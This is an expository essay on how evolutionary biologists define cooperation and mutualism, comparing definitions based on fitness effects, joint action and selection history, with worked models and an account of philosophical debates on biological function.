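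Whether both parties gain can also depend on how many predators and partners there are. Bshary and Bergmüller note that ants' protection is worth more to their partners than the food they provide in years with many predators, but not when there are few predators to drive off. According to Bronstein and Sridhar, the benefits of extra partners eventually level off while the harms keep growing, so ants that recruit their nestmates very effectively may turn a mutualism into an antagonistic relationship. Averaging over a lifetime removes some of this variation, but the result still depends on how common the bad years are.

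By-product mutualisms may be less vulnerable to such changes. Six and Biedermann argue that these mutualisms cannot shift into antagonism because providing the benefits requires no extra sacrifice. If so, a two-way definition would reliably include by-product mutualisms but sometimes exclude partnerships in which one side makes a sacrifice, which is nearly the opposite of what critics of the effect definition want.

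### Requiring joint action

Taborsky would rather define cooperation as "acting together". His example is a three-year-old who helps her parent wash the dishes. Her help probably does nothing for anyone's fitness, so it isn't cooperation under a definition based on fitness effects, but it plainly is in everyday speech. Taborsky wants to keep this descriptive meaning and use "mutualism" for actions that benefit both parties, whether or not they belong to the same species.

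He also quotes a more detailed definition by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, who define cooperation as voluntary joint action that produces, or could produce, a benefit for at least one participant that the participants could not have produced individually. Observers can apply this definition without knowing anything about fitness, and it includes hunts that fail. It excludes the vultures, which arrive after the lions have made the kill. But "voluntary" is hard to apply to plants and bacteria, so the definition would probably exclude much of what biologists study as cooperation.

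Benefits from joint action can also be by-products. If two golden jackals catch more by hunting the same prey than each would alone, Bergmüller and colleagues consider the benefit to each a by-product of the other's hunting. But they add, following the biologist Ronald Noë, that if the jackals succeed because they coordinate, the coordination may itself be an investment, and each animal's contribution to it needs explaining. Taborsky replies that the total burden of the hunt on each animal is what matters. A lion may have to adjust to its partner and still use less effort than it would hunting alone, so coordination isn't enough to show that either animal is making a sacrifice for the other.

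Some researchers require both joint action and mutual benefit. *The Relative Importance of “Cooperative Context” and Kinship in Structuring Cooperative Behavior*, a study of Saami reindeer herders, defines cooperation as collective action in which at least two individuals interact or coordinate to achieve a mutual benefit. It cites whale hunters in Indonesia, who get more per person by hunting together than by fishing alone. This definition covers the whalers but excludes one-sided altruism, which definitions based only on joint action also tend to miss.

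### Requiring a trait for obtaining the benefit

Connor set a different condition, for mutualism rather than cooperation. He imagines two plants that happen to grow together. One leaks nutrients that feed the other, whose thorns protect them both. Connor excludes such accidental benefits. He counts a mutually beneficial association as mutualism only if at least one party has a trait that seems to have been modified to obtain benefits from the other. The trait may be as complex as a flower or as simple as an attraction to the other species, so many mixed-species groups qualify.

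Connor also considers birds that eat the flies around cows. By one definition he discusses, this is a direct mutualism if the birds pick flies off the cows' backs and an indirect one if they only chase flies in the pasture. Connor cares more about what the animals have evolved to do. He would consider the relationship a mutualism if cows began to call the birds when flies landed on them. Impala do something similar when they help oxpeckers reach ticks in awkward places, such as inside their ears. It's less clear why a bird's evolved attraction to cows would not be enough, since Connor requires a modified trait in only one party.

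Such traits can be hard to recognise. Connor admits that we might not notice if a cow bothered by flies wandered to a pasture with more birds. The behaviour is more obvious in reef fish, which swim to particular places where cleaners remove their parasites.

Connor's condition excludes the lions and vultures because the lions gain nothing, however well adapted vultures are to finding carcasses. It includes the gazelles if they have evolved to seek safety near others. But it loses much of the effect definition's main advantage, because deciding whether a trait has been modified to obtain a benefit requires some evidence about its evolution.

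That evidence may concern only the party that receives the benefit. In the Olympic rainforest, trees carry mats of living and dead plants up to 30 centimetres thick on their branches, and grow roots into the mats to take up nutrients. Connor describes these roots as an adaptation for getting more by-product benefits from the plants. The roots are good evidence that selection favoured taking the nutrients, but not that it favoured the plants for providing them.

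## Cooperation defined by what it was selected for

In cooperatively breeding species, adults that help raise others' young may gain directly or, if the young are relatives, indirectly. West and colleagues wanted a definition of cooperation that covered both cases, so they objected to Lehmann and Keller's use of the word only for behaviour that raises the actor's direct fitness. Under that usage, a bird that helped at the nest like any other cooperative breeder would not be cooperating if it gained only through its relatives.

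The effect definition covers both kinds of help, but West and colleagues thought it too broad because it counts elephants as cooperating with the beetles that use their dung. They added the condition that selection favours the behaviour because it benefits the recipient, and West and Griffin kept this condition in 2024.

Under this definition, a behaviour can be cooperation even if its benefit to the recipient is only part of the reason it was selected. A bacterium that releases siderophores can take up some of the iron they bind, while its neighbours take up the rest. If selection favours siderophore production partly because of the producer's share and partly because the neighbours are relatives, it is cooperation. The definition sets no minimum for how much the benefit to relatives must contribute to selection.

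### Two bacteria and their waste

West and colleagues illustrate the definition with two imaginary species of bacteria, A and B, each of which feeds on the other's waste. Releasing waste benefits both the cell that gets rid of it and the cell that eats it (+/+), but West and colleagues do not call this cooperation.

Definitions that require both parties to gain also exclude dung production, but they include the two bacteria that feed on each other's waste. West and Griffin describe such exchanges as "eating each other's poo". Yet each bacterium's release of waste has the same explanation as dung production. The fact that one bacterium eats the waste doesn't explain why the other releases it, even though both benefit.

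Now suppose A evolves to produce more waste than it otherwise would. B benefits and releases more of its own waste, which feeds A. If the extra production lowers an A cell's fitness by 1 unit and the extra food raises it by 3, the cell gains 2. If B could not use the extra waste, the cell would lose 1. Selection therefore favours the extra production because it benefits B, and West and colleagues class this interaction as cooperation. It is a case of pseudo-reciprocity, in which A helps B and gains from B's self-serving behaviour. Only A's extra production clearly meets the definition, since B may release more waste just because it is growing faster.

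The extra food must also reach the cells that overproduce. Suppose it spreads evenly among ten A cells, only one of which overproduces. That cell gives up 1 and gets back 0.3, while the other nine get 0.3 without giving up anything. But if all ten belong to an overproducing clone, each gives up 1 and gets back 3. West and Griffin note that bacteria often grow beside members of their own clone. Ordinary waste release, by contrast, benefits a cell whoever its neighbours are.

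The two definitions classify these and some earlier cases as follows:

| Behaviour | Actor/recipient | Effect definition | Selection definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sterile worker ant raises its mother's offspring | −/+ | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| A bacterium releases ordinary waste that another eats | +/+ | Cooperation | Not cooperation |
| A bacterium makes extra waste because feeding its partner brings a return | +/+ | Cooperation | Cooperation |
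| A cherry tree makes nectar for ants | +/+ | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Ants eat the caterpillars on the tree | +/+ | Cooperation | Not cooperation |
| A mouse strays into the open and feeds an owl | −/+ | Cooperation | Not cooperation |

West and colleagues conclude that their definition includes all altruism and some mutual benefit. They apply Hamilton's categories only to behaviours that selection has favoured. Selection has not favoured wandering into the path of owls, so the mouse's mistake is not altruism, even though it lowers the mouse's fitness and raises the owl's. The selection definition therefore excludes accidental victims without a separate rule about mistakes or agreement.

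### Present and past selection

A common textbook definition requires an adaptation to have arisen through selection for its current role. West and colleagues also consider the forces that maintain a trait now. Acacia ants may have first protected trees as a by-product of eating insects. If selection now maintains their attacks on insects because a healthy tree houses and feeds them better, the attacks count as cooperation even if they began as a by-product.

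West and colleagues suspect that origin and maintenance seldom differ enough to matter, but they give an example from social insects of a case where they might. In some species, workers give up reproduction to help a queen. This behavior is hard to evolve when queens mate with several males, because many workers are then only half-sisters. But once a species has workers, its queens can evolve to mate with several males. A biologist who looked only at such a species today could underestimate how important high relatedness was when its workers first evolved.

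In *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*, Birch similarly proposes defining all of Hamilton's categories by the recent history of selection on a social behaviour instead of its current effects on fitness. On one common account of biological function, this means classifying behaviours by what they are for.

A trait's current effects can mislead when an animal or microbe is in unusual surroundings. Siderophores are of no use to bacteria in a flask with plenty of available iron. West and Griffin compare testing them there to studying cooperative hunting in African wild dogs that live in a zoo and have all the food they want. A test in the flask would show no benefit to neighbours, but it would reveal little about why the bacteria evolved to make siderophores.

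### Signals and cues

Biologists who study communication make a similar distinction between signals and cues. West and colleagues cite the definitions of John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who call an act or structure a signal if it changes the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. A cue is any feature that an animal can use as a guide to action. A male frog's call is a signal to females, while the carbon dioxide in human breath is a cue that mosquitoes follow to find people to bite.

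Under this definition, a trait is cooperative only if it was selected for at least partly because it benefits another individual. A by-product benefit doesn't meet this condition, because the trait that produces it would persist without the recipient. Elephants would produce dung even if no beetles used it, whereas a bacterium that made extra waste for a partner would be at a disadvantage if the partner died out. Mosquitoes and frogs illustrate the same difference. Mosquitoes find people by their breath, but people would go on breathing out if mosquitoes disappeared. Male frogs call to attract females, and if females stopped responding, selection would favour males that saved their energy.

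The analogy is inexact because a signal requires evolution in both the sender and the receiver, whereas the selection definition of cooperation requires nothing of the recipient. West and colleagues also acknowledge that the definition of a signal could include reciprocity, in which one animal's help changes another's behaviour through its material benefits rather than through information. The analogy shows that classifying behaviour by why it evolved can be useful, but it doesn't show which class should be called "cooperation". Someone who preferred the effect definition could still distinguish by-product benefits from other kinds of cooperation, just as biologists distinguish cues from signals.

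### Design for delivering benefits

A decade before West and colleagues' review, Tooby and Cosmides (1996) made a related argument about altruism in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*. They argued that the cost of an act can't show whether it evolved to help others or helps them by accident, although they thought biologists had defined altruism by its cost partly to make that distinction. A gazelle that walks towards a hidden lion and gets eaten bears a very high cost and benefits the lion, but nothing about the gazelle evolved to feed lions.

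Tooby and Cosmides proposed looking instead for evidence of design. The lens, iris and focusing muscles of an eye work together too well to have been arranged for seeing by accident. Biologists can likewise ask whether an animal has complex machinery that reliably benefits others, and whether those benefits explain how the machinery is organised. Tooby and Cosmides call machinery that meets both tests an adaptation for altruism, even if the actor loses nothing or benefits by using it. Their "altruism" is therefore much broader than Hamilton's and closer to what West and colleagues call cooperation.

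McCullough and Pedersen (2013), in *The Evolution of Generosity*, use a similar criterion to define "benefit-delivery devices" as biological systems that evolved at least partly because of the benefits they deliver to other organisms. They exclude the case of a lost person who follows someone else back to camp, because the person in front is going home anyway and the follower takes advantage of it.

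Tooby and Cosmides use the same situation to show how an incidental benefit could become a designed one. Suppose the person in front has several equally good things to do, only one of which helps the lost person. A small reward would then be enough to make her choose that one. Selection could favour individuals who reward others for incidental help, if the others can learn which action brought the reward. Eventually, the reward could become the only reason for the action.

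This route avoids an obstacle to the evolution of reciprocity. A lone animal that plays tit-for-tat among animals that never help loses fitness by doing each of them a first favour, and gets nothing back. An animal that rewards incidental benefits doesn't need partners who already reciprocate. But its partners must be able to group their own actions by how those actions benefit others, or they may not repeat the right one. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that few species can do this, and that this may limit social exchange more than the fitness lost by helping does.

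Design is good evidence that a behaviour meets the selection definition, but the definition does not require it. A bacterium could evolve to make extra waste for a partner through a small change in its metabolism, which would not look like complex machinery. Design also takes many generations to evolve, so it is better evidence of past selection than of the present selection that West and colleagues emphasise. An animal may still have elaborate machinery for delivering a benefit that no longer brings it any return.

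### What the definition leaves out

As soon as the selection definition appeared, Kokko (2007) noticed in *Cooperative behaviour and cooperative breeding* that it excludes by-product mutualism. Some later authors have kept the broader usage. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* uses "cooperation" for behaviour that benefits someone else. *The Limits of Our Explanation* follows Sachs and colleagues in order to have a word that covers both altruism and mutual benefit. But the selection definition also includes behaviour of both kinds, so this isn't a reason to prefer the effect definition.

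The exclusion is also narrower than it may appear. Bergmüller and colleagues had treated one form of group augmentation as by-product mutualism. In this form, a helper benefits just from living in a larger group, whether or not the young it raised ever help in return. Kokko points out that the helper still makes an investment, which may reduce its chance of survival, so she concludes that this help is cooperation even by West and colleagues' strict criterion.

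Birch (2013), in *Kin Selection*, argues that a technical definition should include the obvious examples of cooperation and exclude things that nobody would ordinarily call cooperation. One of his obvious examples is the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*. When food runs out, its separate amoebae gather into a single body, and about a fifth of them die to form a stalk that holds up the others' spores. A shark eating a seal is a case to exclude. The selection definition classifies both correctly, whereas the effect definition counts the seal as a cooperator. Joint hunting is harder to classify than either.

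But two jackals that chase the same prey also look like an obvious case of cooperation. Under the selection definition, they cooperate only if selection favours some part of what they do because it helps the other jackal. If each jackal simply hunts in the way that gets it the most food, neither is cooperating, however well they seem to work together. Defenders of the definition can accept this and call the hunt mutually beneficial, but they have to give up a natural use of the word "cooperation".

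### Facts that are hard to establish

West and colleagues accept that some +/+ behaviours are hard to classify under their definition, but reply that the difficulty shows how important the question is. The strength of this reply depends on whether the answer matters for anything besides word choice.

Researchers can investigate some behaviours by experiment. West and Griffin describe a test that compares a bacterial strain that makes a shared product with an otherwise identical strain that doesn't. If making the product is cooperative, the producers should grow better than the non-producers when each strain grows alone, but worse when the strains grow together, because the non-producers can then use the product without using resources to make it. According to West and Griffin, most tests under more natural conditions have confirmed that such products are cooperative.

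Ordinary waste release should fail the second part of this test, because a cell that kept its waste would harm itself. But some cooperation might fail it too. If a cell that produced extra waste got most of the resulting benefit itself, it would outgrow its neighbours in a mixed culture. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence of cooperation than failing it is of a by-product.

Researchers also need a word for what they see before they can explain it. The paper on morality and commitment makes this point about separating costly from mutually beneficial cooperation. If a behaviour has an immediate cost, researchers can't tell which kind it is until they have explained it. The selection definition has the same problem. Researchers can get round it with a provisional label, as West and Griffin do when they call a strain a "putative cooperator" until the test is done.

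Making siderophores may raise or lower the producer's lifetime fitness, depending on how much of the iron it gets back, so biologists may not know whether the behaviour is altruism or mutual benefit. But it is cooperation in either case if selection favours it partly because it benefits neighbours. West and colleagues also describe predictions that don't depend on this distinction. In cooperatively breeding vertebrates, for instance, researchers can predict how strongly helpers will favour relatives from how much their help benefits the young, without knowing how much the helpers gain directly.

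### Whether the dispute is only about a word

Both sides explain elephant dung the same way and disagree only about whether to call producing it cooperation. West and colleagues open their paper with a remark by the biologist Alan Grafen that a "difference of approach is purely didactic" and involves no substantive disagreement. If a writer states which definition is in use and keeps to it, either definition leaves the explanation of the elephant and the beetles unchanged.

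Several general claims about cooperation are true under one definition and false or unproven under the other. One is that cooperation is common. This is almost certain under the effect definition, because organisms are always doing things that can benefit others. Under the selection definition, biologists need evidence about why each behaviour evolved to support the claim. Tooby and Cosmides give a reason to expect complex adaptations for helping to be rare: there are far more ways to damage a working organism than to improve it.

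The definition also affects whether cooperation needs a special explanation. McCullough and Pedersen ask why mutants that keep everything for themselves don't replace animals that spend resources on others. That question doesn't arise for by-products, so biologists who call cooperation one of the great problems of evolution can't mean everything the effect definition includes.

Writers cause confusion when they use one definition to show that cooperation is common and the other to show that it is puzzling. John Templeton Foundation's *The evolution of cooperation* (2019) argues that biologists could ignore one odd bird that helped at a nest, but that "cooperation is ubiquitous in the natural world". Its examples are lions that hunt together, flowers that give bees nectar, and bacteria that make resources their neighbours need. Flowers make nectar because feeding bees brings pollination, so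 they qualify under both definitions. The bacteria qualify under both only if selection favours making the resources partly because they benefit the neighbours, and each lion may be hunting only for itself. The puzzle may therefore be less widespread than the list suggests.

Calling a behaviour "not cooperation" could also mislead readers into thinking that it is unimportant or already understood. *What is the problem of evolutionary altruism?* argues that the usual terminology similarly leads biologists to dismiss some altruism as "merely apparent" without a good theoretical reason. West and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, stressing that mutually beneficial behaviour is no less interesting than altruistic behaviour.

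West and Griffin want to keep a common word mainly because it lets biologists apply ideas from one group of organisms to another. For example, kin selection predicts more cooperation where relatedness is higher. Bacteria fit this prediction, since species whose groups grow from a single clone are more likely to have sterile helper cells than species whose cells come together from different places. There is no reason to expect waste release to follow this pattern, because a cell must get rid of waste whether or not its neighbours are related to it. A study that counted waste release as cooperation could therefore find a weaker link between cooperation and relatedness, even if kin selection fully explained the sterile helpers.

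## What it means to be selected because of a benefit

Selection can make a behaviour common without favouring all its effects. To apply the selection definition, biologists need to know which of those effects explain the behaviour's success. It helps to distinguish selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it, as the philosopher Elliott Sober did in 1984, using a toy as an illustration.

Sober's *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010) describes a toy containing coloured balls and a stack of disks, with smaller holes in each disk than in the one above. The red balls are the largest, the yellow balls are smaller and the green balls are the smallest. When someone shakes the toy, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow balls settle in the middle and the green balls reach the bottom. If reaching the bottom counts as surviving, there is selection of green balls. But they get through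 the holes because they are small, and their colour makes no difference, so there is selection for being small but not for being green.

In Sober's definition, there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. A trait that merely accompanies the cause can spread just as fast. This may happen because one gene affects both traits, or because the gene for one lies close to the gene for the other on the same chromosome, which biologists call genetic hitchhiking. A helpful behaviour could spread in either way even if helping did the actor no good.

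For cooperation, the question is whether selection favours a behaviour because of one of its effects, the recipient's benefit. On Sober's definition, a trait is an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it did that thing. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they are presumably an adaptation only for pumping. Likewise, selection favours a behaviour because of its benefit to the recipient only if that benefit helps to cause the actor's success. The beetles' gain from elephant dung does not help to cause the elephants' success, so, like the colour of the balls, it is a by-product of selection.

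### Two ways for both parties to gain

An act can benefit both parties by producing two separate gains, as dung production does for elephants and beetles. An act can also benefit the actor by benefiting the recipient. For example, a cherry tree produces nectar that feeds ants, and the ants protect the tree. If the ants could no longer digest nectar, the tree would lose its sugar and get nothing back. Kin selection has the same structure, although the recipient need not do anything in return.

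A return from the recipient shows that a trait was selected because of its benefit to the recipient only if that benefit produced the return. Suppose an insect visits a flower because of its colour, pollinates it, and happens to find shelter there from the rain. Both gain, but the insect would have come without the shelter, so the plant's success does not depend on the insect's benefit.

Many behaviours combine the two patterns. Siderophore production, for example, can do so when neighbouring cells are related. To classify such a behaviour, biologists need to separate the actor's direct benefit from the benefit it gains through the recipient.

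### How much of a behaviour the benefit explains

A simple model shows how to do this, using invented numbers as an illustration. Suppose an animal digs for *x* hours a day at a burrow that it shares with a neighbour. Each hour of digging is worth *a* to the digger and *b* to the neighbour. A share *s* of the neighbour's gain comes back to the digger, either because the neighbour's success helps it later or because the two are related. Digging costs *kx*²/2 in total, so each hour is more tiring than the one before. The digger's payoff is

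*ax* + *sbx* − *kx*²/2

At any point, digging a little longer brings in *a* + *sb* per hour and costs *kx* per hour. Selection favours more digging until the cost catches up with the gain, which happens when

*x* = (*a* + *sb*)/*k*

Let *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *k* = 1. If none of the neighbour's gain comes back to the digger, *s* is zero and selection favours 3 hours of digging. If a fifth comes back, *s* is 0.2 and selection favours 4 hours. If the neighbour is a rival whose success harms the digger, for example by leaving it less food, *s* is negative. When *s* is −0.2, selection favours 2 hours.

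Changing the neighbour's gain while keeping everything else the same shows whether that gain matters:

| Favoured hours of digging | *b* = 0 | *b* = 5 | *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing comes back (*s* = 0)** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **A fifth comes back (*s* = 0.2)** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **The neighbour is a rival (*s* = −0.2)** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If none of the neighbour's gain, *b*, returns to the animal that digs, selection favours the same digging time however large *b* is, so the gain is a by-product. If a fifth of it returns, the favoured digging time rises with *b*, so the neighbour's gain is part of the reason why selection favours digging. If the neighbour is a rival, the favoured time falls as *b* rises, because selection reduces digging that helps a rival. The test for cooperation is therefore whether the favoured digging time rises with *b*.

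Under the effect definition, the digger cooperates whenever *b* is above zero. Even the rival gets 2 hours of digging, worth 10 to it. Under the selection definition, the digger cooperates only if part of the neighbour's gain comes back to the digger.

In the model, the neighbour's gain explains only part of the digging. When selection favours 4 hours, 3 of them would be worth digging for the animal's own sake. Leaving aside any return from the neighbour, a fourth hour lowers the animal's payoff from 4.5 to 4. But that hour gives the neighbour 5, of which 1 comes back, so the digger gains 0.5 overall. The fourth hour is therefore an investment in the neighbour. The digger gets something back for the first 3 hours too, but it would have dug them anyway.

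West and colleagues require only that selection favour a behaviour partly because of its benefit to the recipient, so 4 hours of digging count as cooperation. But it would be misleading to say that the animal digs for 4 hours because it helps the neighbour, since the neighbour would have received 15 of its total benefit of 20 as a by-product.

Researchers can seldom change *b* alone. But the favoured amount depends on *s* and *b* only through their product, so researchers can often learn the same thing by changing *s*. In the siderophore experiments, they did this by varying how closely related the cells in a population were.

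### When the test is hard to apply

A behaviour can be partly due to the recipient's benefit even if it would persist without the recipient. If the neighbour stopped gaining from the burrow, selection would still favour 3 hours of digging. An observer who noticed only that the digging continued might conclude that the neighbour's gain had never mattered, but a drop in the hours would show that it had. The comparison would also have to last long enough for selection to act. Over a few days, it would show only whether the animal adjusts its behaviour to its company.

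Other traits are all or nothing, so they can't be measured in hours. In the earlier example, the actor loses 1 and gains 3 from an act that also gives its partner 2. If the two animals are unrelated and meet only once, the act leaves the actor better off by 2. If they are full siblings, half of the partner's gain also counts, and the advantage rises to 3. Selection favours the act in both cases, but more strongly between siblings.

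The extra advantage would matter if the act became more costly. At a cost of 3.5, selection would favour the act between siblings but not between unrelated animals. Biologists could therefore test whether the partner's gain influences selection by comparing populations in which the act has different costs.

Now suppose the sibling gains 4, which is worth 2 to the actor. Either this 2 or the actor's own gain of 3 would alone outweigh the original cost of 1. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. If we counted something as a cause only when the outcome would not have happened without it, neither gain would explain why selection favours the act. That can't be right, because selection would not favour the act if both gains were absent.

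Sober acknowledges that overdetermination may be a problem for simple links between causes and what would have happened without them, but thinks it requires, at most, stating the link more carefully. For all-or-nothing traits, a natural refinement is to test whether the trait's advantage over its alternative rises with the recipient's gain. The advantage does rise with the sibling's gain, so the act counts as cooperation even though selection would have favoured it without that gain.

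### Effects that cancel out

A benefit can also influence selection in two opposite ways. Suppose the digger's neighbour is both a relative and a rival. Kinship adds 0.2 to *s* and competition subtracts 0.2, so selection favours 3 hours of digging however much the neighbour gains.

Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, argues that selection can still act in such cases. He starts from an imaginary population from Sober (1984), in which one type of organism is more vulnerable to disease and the other to predators. If the two dangers balance exactly, both types survive equally well and neither becomes more common. But disease still kills more of one type and predators more of the other, so there is selection for resistance to each danger.

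One trait can have opposing effects too. Male water boatmen, a kind of aquatic insect, have a claw-like segment on their front legs. In a laboratory study by Candolin that Jeler discusses, females preferred males with large segments, but large segments were a disadvantage when males competed directly with each other for mates. If the two effects cancelled out, changing the segment's size would not change a male's success. Jeler still counts segment size as a "contributing cause", because changing it would make a difference if one of the two effects were held fixed.

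On this view, the neighbour's gain strengthens selection for digging through kinship and weakens it through competition. Selection would favour exactly the same digging if the neighbour gained nothing, so it seems more sensible to judge by the overall effect and call the neighbour's benefit a by-product. Someone could still say, because of the kinship effect, that selection favours the digging partly because of the neighbour's gain.

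### Effects that always occur together

In Sober's toy, every small ball is green and every green ball is small. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong* that natural selection cannot distinguish between traits that always occur together. They accepted that scientists can separate causes by experiment. If someone gets tipsy on whisky with ice, we can serve each separately to find out which is responsible. But natural selection has no mind, and they thought it could respond only to differences in how much organisms reproduce.

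Sober replied that one trait can cause success while another merely accompanies it, even though selection has no mind. The toy has no intentions either, and it still sorts by size. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected that whether the toy selects big or small balls depends on what its user wants. Sober agreed, but pointed out that it sorts by size in either case. In nature there is no such choice, because selection favours traits that improve survival and reproduction.

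Fodor had made a similar argument earlier. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replied that the argument implies that farm pests were not selected for resistance to the insecticide DDT. He rejected it because biologists have excellent evidence for claims that such selection occurred.

With hearts, researchers would muffle the noise without stopping the pumping, then stop the pumping without stopping the noise. They can also disable, or "knock out", one of two genes that always occur together. In the burrow example, they could give the neighbour an equally good burrow, so that it no longer gained from the other animal's digging. If selection still favoured the same amount of digging after many generations, the neighbour's gain would have been a by-product, even though in nature the two animals had always gained together.

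Knocking out a gene can mislead researchers who are interested in only one of its effects. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, describes two studies of the gene *Syk*, which researchers disabled in mice because they thought it was important for developing certain immune cells. Most of the mice died before birth or soon after, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain the gene for its role in blood vessels, whatever it does for immunity. Similarly, if animals do worse without a gene for helping, the reason may be that the gene also does something else they need.

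### Gains that depend on each other

The model assumes that an hour of digging has the same value whatever the neighbour does. Van Veelen, in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, shows what can go wrong when the value of helping depends on what the partner does. In one of his examples, two individuals each get 2 if neither helps and 3 if both do. If only one helps, the helper gets 0.1 and the other gets 3.1. Helping therefore lowers the helper's payoff by 1.9 and raises the partner's by 1.1 if the partner does not help, but lowers the helper's by only 0.1 and raises the partner's by 2.9 if the partner does.

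Suppose helpers are rare, but relatedness is so high that a helper has an 80% chance of being paired with another helper. Helpers then get 2.42 on average, while almost all the others get 2, so helping spreads. But if we measure the effects of one individual's helping among partners that do not help, the benefit is 1.1 and the cost 1.9. Since 0.8 × 1.1 is 0.88, which is less than 1.9, Hamilton's rule with these values wrongly predicts that helping will not spread. Helpers succeed because two of them together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. There is then no single value of *b* to vary, and no obvious way to work out how much of the result is due to each gain.

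Biologists can avoid such failures by estimating *b* statistically, from how individuals' fitness varies with the help their companions give. Van Veelen notes that Hamilton's rule then always matches the direction of selection. But it does so even if the statistical model leaves out something important. For example, a model that includes only siblings and one that also includes cousins can give different values for the benefit of having a helpful sibling, and the rule will hold with both. So when the rule holds with such an estimate, that is not good evidence that the benefit caused the behaviour to spread. For that, researchers need to know what would happen if the benefit changed.

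### Traits that began as something else

The reason selection maintains a trait can differ from the reason the trait first evolved. Darwin noticed that the gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull help it through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles have these gaps too, even though they only have to break out of an egg. He inferred that the gaps had arisen through the laws of growth and that mammals had later taken advantage of them.

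Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, reserved "adaptation" for features that selection built for their present role. They introduced "exaptation" for features that evolved for another use, or for none, and later became useful in their present role. They called what an adaptation usefully does its "function" and what an exaptation usefully does its "effect". Their term "aptation" covers both adaptations and exaptations.

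Many features combine adaptation and exaptation. In one account of bird evolution that Gould and Vrba use as an illustration, feathers first kept animals warm. They later helped with catching insects, and selection made them larger because of this benefit. The larger feathers then became useful for flight. The black heron also spreads its wings to shade shallow water while hunting for fish. Its wings seem no different from those of related species that don't hunt this way, so they are an exaptation for shading, while its habit of spreading them is an adaptation.

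Exaptations can also begin as by-products. Female spotted hyenas have external genitals that look almost the same as a male's, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk concluded that the females' genitals must have evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested that they were a by-product of high levels of male hormones, which might also explain why females are larger than males and dominate them. A 1979 study found similar hormone levels in both sexes. In two related species, females have lower levels than males and don't have such genitals. Gould and Vrba admitted that selection for the greeting could instead have raised the hormone levels. The genitals' usefulness in greetings doesn't show whether the high hormone levels or the selection came first.

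The same caution applies to cooperation. When bacteria that feed on each other's waste evolve to release more of it, the original release is, in Gould and Vrba's terms, an exaptation for feeding the partner, while the increase is an adaptation for it. *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* likewise argues that biologists must distinguish a feature's origin from its current usefulness. It gives the example of snails that brood their young in a space that arose as a by-product of how their shells grow.

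### What a trait is for

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about biological function. On historical accounts, which became influential through Larry Wright's work in the 1970s, a trait's function helps explain why the trait exists. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed versions in which, roughly, a trait's function is whatever selection favoured it for. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because selection favoured ancestral hearts for pumping blood. Neither Millikan nor Neander limited how long ago this selection could have happened.

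Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths added that the selection must be recent. Otherwise, the function of bones might be to store phosphate, which is one suggestion for why they first evolved. Griffiths also wanted to explain why traits can lose their functions. Selection once favoured eyes for seeing, but they may become useless to animals that move into dark caves. He considered a period long enough to matter if a useless trait would normally begin to degenerate within it.

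Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of a larger system, whatever the part's history. On this account, elephant dung can have the function of feeding beetles if we are explaining how a grassland recycles nutrients. The effect definition of cooperation is close to Cummins's account, while the selection definition is closer to the historical accounts of function.

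Schwartz objects that a useful trait may not have undergone any recent selection for what it does. If every individual has the trait, there may be no variation for selection to act on. Even when worse versions arise, selection may remove them for other reasons. For example, birds with feathers that were bad for flying might die of cold before they tried to fly. Schwartz proposes instead that a trait has a function if selection once favoured it, perhaps long ago, for an effect that has recently contributed to survival and reproduction.

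The accounts classify a benefit to another individual as follows:

| Is benefiting the recipient a function of the trait? | Selection at any time | Recent selection | Schwartz | Present effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit has always been a by-product | No | No | No | Can be |
| It began as a by-product but now helps to maintain the trait | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can be |
| Selection favoured it long ago, but the recipient has died out | Yes | No | No | No |
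| It still brings a return, but the trait has not varied recently | Yes | Usually no | Yes | Can be |
| A new mutation has just produced it | No | No | No | Can be |

The "usually" is needed because Griffiths' version allows a trait to keep its function if selection would have maintained it but too few mutations happened to arise. The digging model similarly gives the amount of digging that selection would favour if animals varied, so a population in which every animal already digs for 4 hours can still pass the test.

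On all the historical accounts, a trait that began as a by-product qualifies only if selection has since favoured it for its benefit to the recipient. Becoming useful to another species isn't enough. The accounts based on recent selection seem to best match West and colleagues' definition, which is based on the selection that now maintains a behaviour, and Birch's similar proposal.

New mutations are harder to classify. A single mutation can make a microbe useful to a host, as when one enabled *Escherichia coli* to support the growth of a stinkbug. At first, such a benefit has no history of selection, so it can't be a function on any historical account. But there is selection for a trait, in Sober's sense, as soon as having it causes greater reproductive success. The mutation could therefore count as cooperation once its bearers begin to outreproduce others because the host's benefit helps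 them in return, even before selection has produced an adaptation. Without such a return, the host's benefit is a by-product, however much the host comes to depend on it.

The selection definition also excludes helpful behaviour that spreads by chance or through genetic hitchhiking. In *Kin Selection*, Birch considered this a reason to prefer the effect definition. The discovery that natural selection explains cooperation should count as a scientific achievement, but the selection definition makes it true by definition. Defenders of the selection definition can reply that biologists still have to discover whether selection favours each helpful behaviour because it benefits others, and whether the benefit returns to the actor through kinship or in some other way.

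## Microbes that feed on each other's waste

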